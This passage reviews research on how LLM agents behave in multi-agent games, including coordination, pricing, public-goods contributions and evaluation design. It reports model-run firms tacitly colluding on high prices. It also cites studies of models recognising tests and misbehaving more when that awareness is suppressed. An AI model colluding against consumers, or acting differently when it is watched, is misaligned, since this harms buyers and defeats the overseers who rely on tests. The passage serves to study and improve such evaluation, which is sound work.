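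When the total was 30 too low, human groups typically raised it by about 23, leaving it 7 short, while groups of models raised it by about 42 and overshot by 12. People also changed their numbers less often, so fewer of them were adjusting at once. In the largest groups, 19% of people kept the same number for an entire game, which no model did. People got faster over successive games, while the models improved little or not at all. These results favour small steps, but the models were already old by 2026 (one was Gemini 2.0 Flash), and the players chose their own step sizes, so this isn't quite the experiment Schelling had in mind.

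A group can also behave differently from its members. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which agents meet in random pairs and each says one of two words. They gain points if the words match, and each remembers its last five meetings. Agents based on Llama 3.1 initially preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the words were "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although the individual models had started with nearly identical preferences.

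Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement chose the same word every time. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a test on two dozen agents may not be enough.

Firms in a market also have conflicting interests. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four inexpensive models set prices for four competing firms over 200 periods, without communicating. Lee's index is 0 if the firms earn what they would in the competitive equilibrium and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly would. When the same model ran all four firms, the index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's average was negative because its firms' prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, not because the firms competed fiercely.

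These results don't tell us what happens when the models share a market:

| Models in the market | Index | Average of their single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

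With only 20 runs per market, none of these differences remains statistically significant after correction for seven comparisons. Lee's result on stability is clearer. Markets without GPT settled on steady prices in at least 14 of 20 runs, compared with at most 5 for markets with GPT.

The opening prices look like Schelling's focal points. The models didn't know how demand depended on price, yet every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at exactly 2.50. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00 for good, although the monopoly price was 2.05 and each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

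### What theory is good for

Firms differ in so many ways that nobody could test them all. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used a theoretical model to select patience and access to data as the differences to test.

Lee's numbers show why patience should matter. A firm earns 0.20 per period when all four charge the monopoly price. By cutting its price to 1.50, it can earn 0.34 for one period, a gain of 0.14. If its rivals then compete for ever, it earns only 0.08 in each later period, a loss of 0.12. If the firm values each period's profit at *δ* times the profit of the period before, those losses are worth 0.12*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, which exceeds the gain only if *δ* is above about 0.54. A less patient firm should undercut, and its rivals should expect it to. Access to data matters because a firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't tell when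 to punish them.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with pairs of sellers run by DeepSeek-R1. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, and two impatient ones charged about the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when only one was patient and to 7% when one had less data than the other. The theory correctly predicted the direction in each case. It couldn't have predicted the 22%, because sufficiently patient sellers can sustain many different prices. It also made no clear prediction about pairing a large model with a small one, which made almost no difference to the price.

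Theory can also identify choices that make no sense no matter what a player believes about the others. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, built such choices into a game for six players, who each start with 40 units and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they all lose everything with probability *p*.

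Paying an equal share leaves each player 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each expects 40(1 − *p*). The group therefore does best by paying exactly 120 when *p* is above 1/2, and nothing when *p* is below 1/2.

Four of the five models paid roughly 20 each at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero, which cost them money and helped nobody. Strong caution could explain paying at low risk but not at zero risk. Someone who tested the models only at high risk would have missed this and concluded that they judged the danger well. When the researchers asked in separate calls which strategy earned more, several models answered correctly and changed their answer with the risk, but went on paying the same amount.

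So theory rules out some outcomes only for agents that pursue the payoffs, and these agents often didn't. Theory still helped the testers choose which cases to try. Without the zero-risk case, they would have mistaken a fixed habit for good judgement.

### New partners

Groups containing only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents reached the target in every one of Huynh's games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of one Qwen agent and five Gemini agents reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. A forecast based on Gemini playing with its own copies would not have predicted these failures.

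Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Four models can fill four seats in 35 ways, ignoring the order, and Lee tested 11 of them. With Affonso's 25 models there would be 20,475. Testers have to choose a sample of partners, and Potter's measure of similarity might help them include some that are very unlike the agent they are testing.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which entrants built agents without knowing the final scenarios or the other players. The organisers tested each agent both as a newcomer in a group made up mostly of unfamiliar agents and in a group made up mostly of its own copies, with a few unfamiliar agents. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

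Partners that follow a fixed script are also useful, because the tester can calculate the best reply to them. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,000 such games, and the models played perfectly in 186. In all 186, the best reply was the equal share that the models usually contributed anyway.

Data on people aren't a reliable guide to how AI agents will cooperate either. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with an experiment in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen cooperated at high rates in both conditions, and Llama and Phi cooperated more when their partners changed.

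### New wording

The instructions in Huynh's game originally said that the group "must" reach the target to prevent a disaster. Neutral wording made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5, which still paid 18 units at zero risk. When the instructions added that only its own final cash mattered, it paid 0.3 units. With the same addition but a 10% risk, it paid about 20.

Deleting two hints about equal shares almost doubled Qwen3-235B's payments, from about 18 units to 35, so it now reached the target but wasted much of its money. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) cites evidence that the language and framing of a game can sometimes change cooperation as much as switching models.

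Schelling thought that the names of a game and its pieces could help determine how people play it, and the same seems to be true of models. A tester should therefore use the instructions the agent will actually receive, add several versions with the same meaning, and report the range of results rather than average away all the variation as noise. If only one version produces cooperation, the forecast applies only to that version.

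### New versions of a model

Such findings age quickly. The earliest well-known tests, reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models that are now long out of date. GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner who had defected once, even if the partner cooperated in every later round. In a game where a couple prefer different evenings out but want to go together, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite while its partner alternated between the two, so they matched only half the time.

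Nobody could have predicted from these results how later models would behave. In Affonso's tests, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Over three generations of Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 28.5% and then 56.8%. All six models faced the same range of opponents, so differences in opponents don't explain these changes.

A company can deal with this by running the same tests on each new version before it replaces the old one. Later models may learn published games during training, so the company should keep some of the games unpublished, as the organisers of the Concordia contest did until the final round.

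### Models that recognise a test

Laboratory games are easy to recognise. Affonso's models chose between "Option J" and "Option F" for points, and Huynh's original instructions named the type of social dilemma. If a model cooperates because it thinks someone is grading it, the test will overstate how cooperative it is.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less inclined to say it was being tested. In some cases it then misbehaved more often in scenarios designed to tempt it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they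 were being tested. None of this evidence comes from games of cooperation, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

Checking whether a model mentions the test isn't enough to tell whether it recognizes the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it examined distinguished internally between tests and ordinary use, at least in some layers of its network.

A better design would hide the game in ordinary work, for example by having two purchasing agents share a budget, and compare the results with records of real transactions. Testers could also tell a random half of the agents that they are in a test. If the two halves behave differently, the forecast is doubtful. Similar behavior is reassuring only if the agents who weren't told didn't suspect a test anyway.

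### Agents that know the forecast

A forecast about agents can change what they do if they read it. In Schelling's example of a mediator, a bystander steps into a traffic jam and starts giving directions, and drivers follow them because they expect the other drivers to. A published forecast could work in the same way. If Holmes and Moriarty want to meet, and both read that travellers in their position get off at Canterbury, they will probably meet there even if the forecaster made that up. A forecast that sellers will settle on a certain high price could also help them do so.

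In the prisoner's dilemma, a forecast of cooperation is more likely to make itself false. Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that its partner would defect once and cooperate in all the other rounds. GPT-4 then defected in every round, which earned it the most points. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one old model and one simple partner, but the result is what we would expect from the payoffs.

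In Huynh's game, a forecast might help the group but still leave the agents to work out who should act on it. Suppose five Gemini agents learn that the Qwen agent will pay nothing in the last round, leaving the pool at 118. If *p* is 1/2, any one of them would gain by paying 2 more, since it would keep 18 for certain instead of having an even chance of 20 or nothing. But only one of them needs to pay, and copies with the same instructions are bad at choosing different actions. If all five pay the extra 2, they waste 8 units between them, and if none does, they miss the target.

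Testers can check for such effects by making a forecast from the first set of games, giving it to fresh copies of the agents, and seeing whether it still comes true. If it doesn't, they revise it and try again. But more than one forecast may pass this test. If Holmes and Moriarty want to meet, for example, a forecast of either Canterbury or Dover would come true, so a tester who publishes one of them helps choose where they meet.
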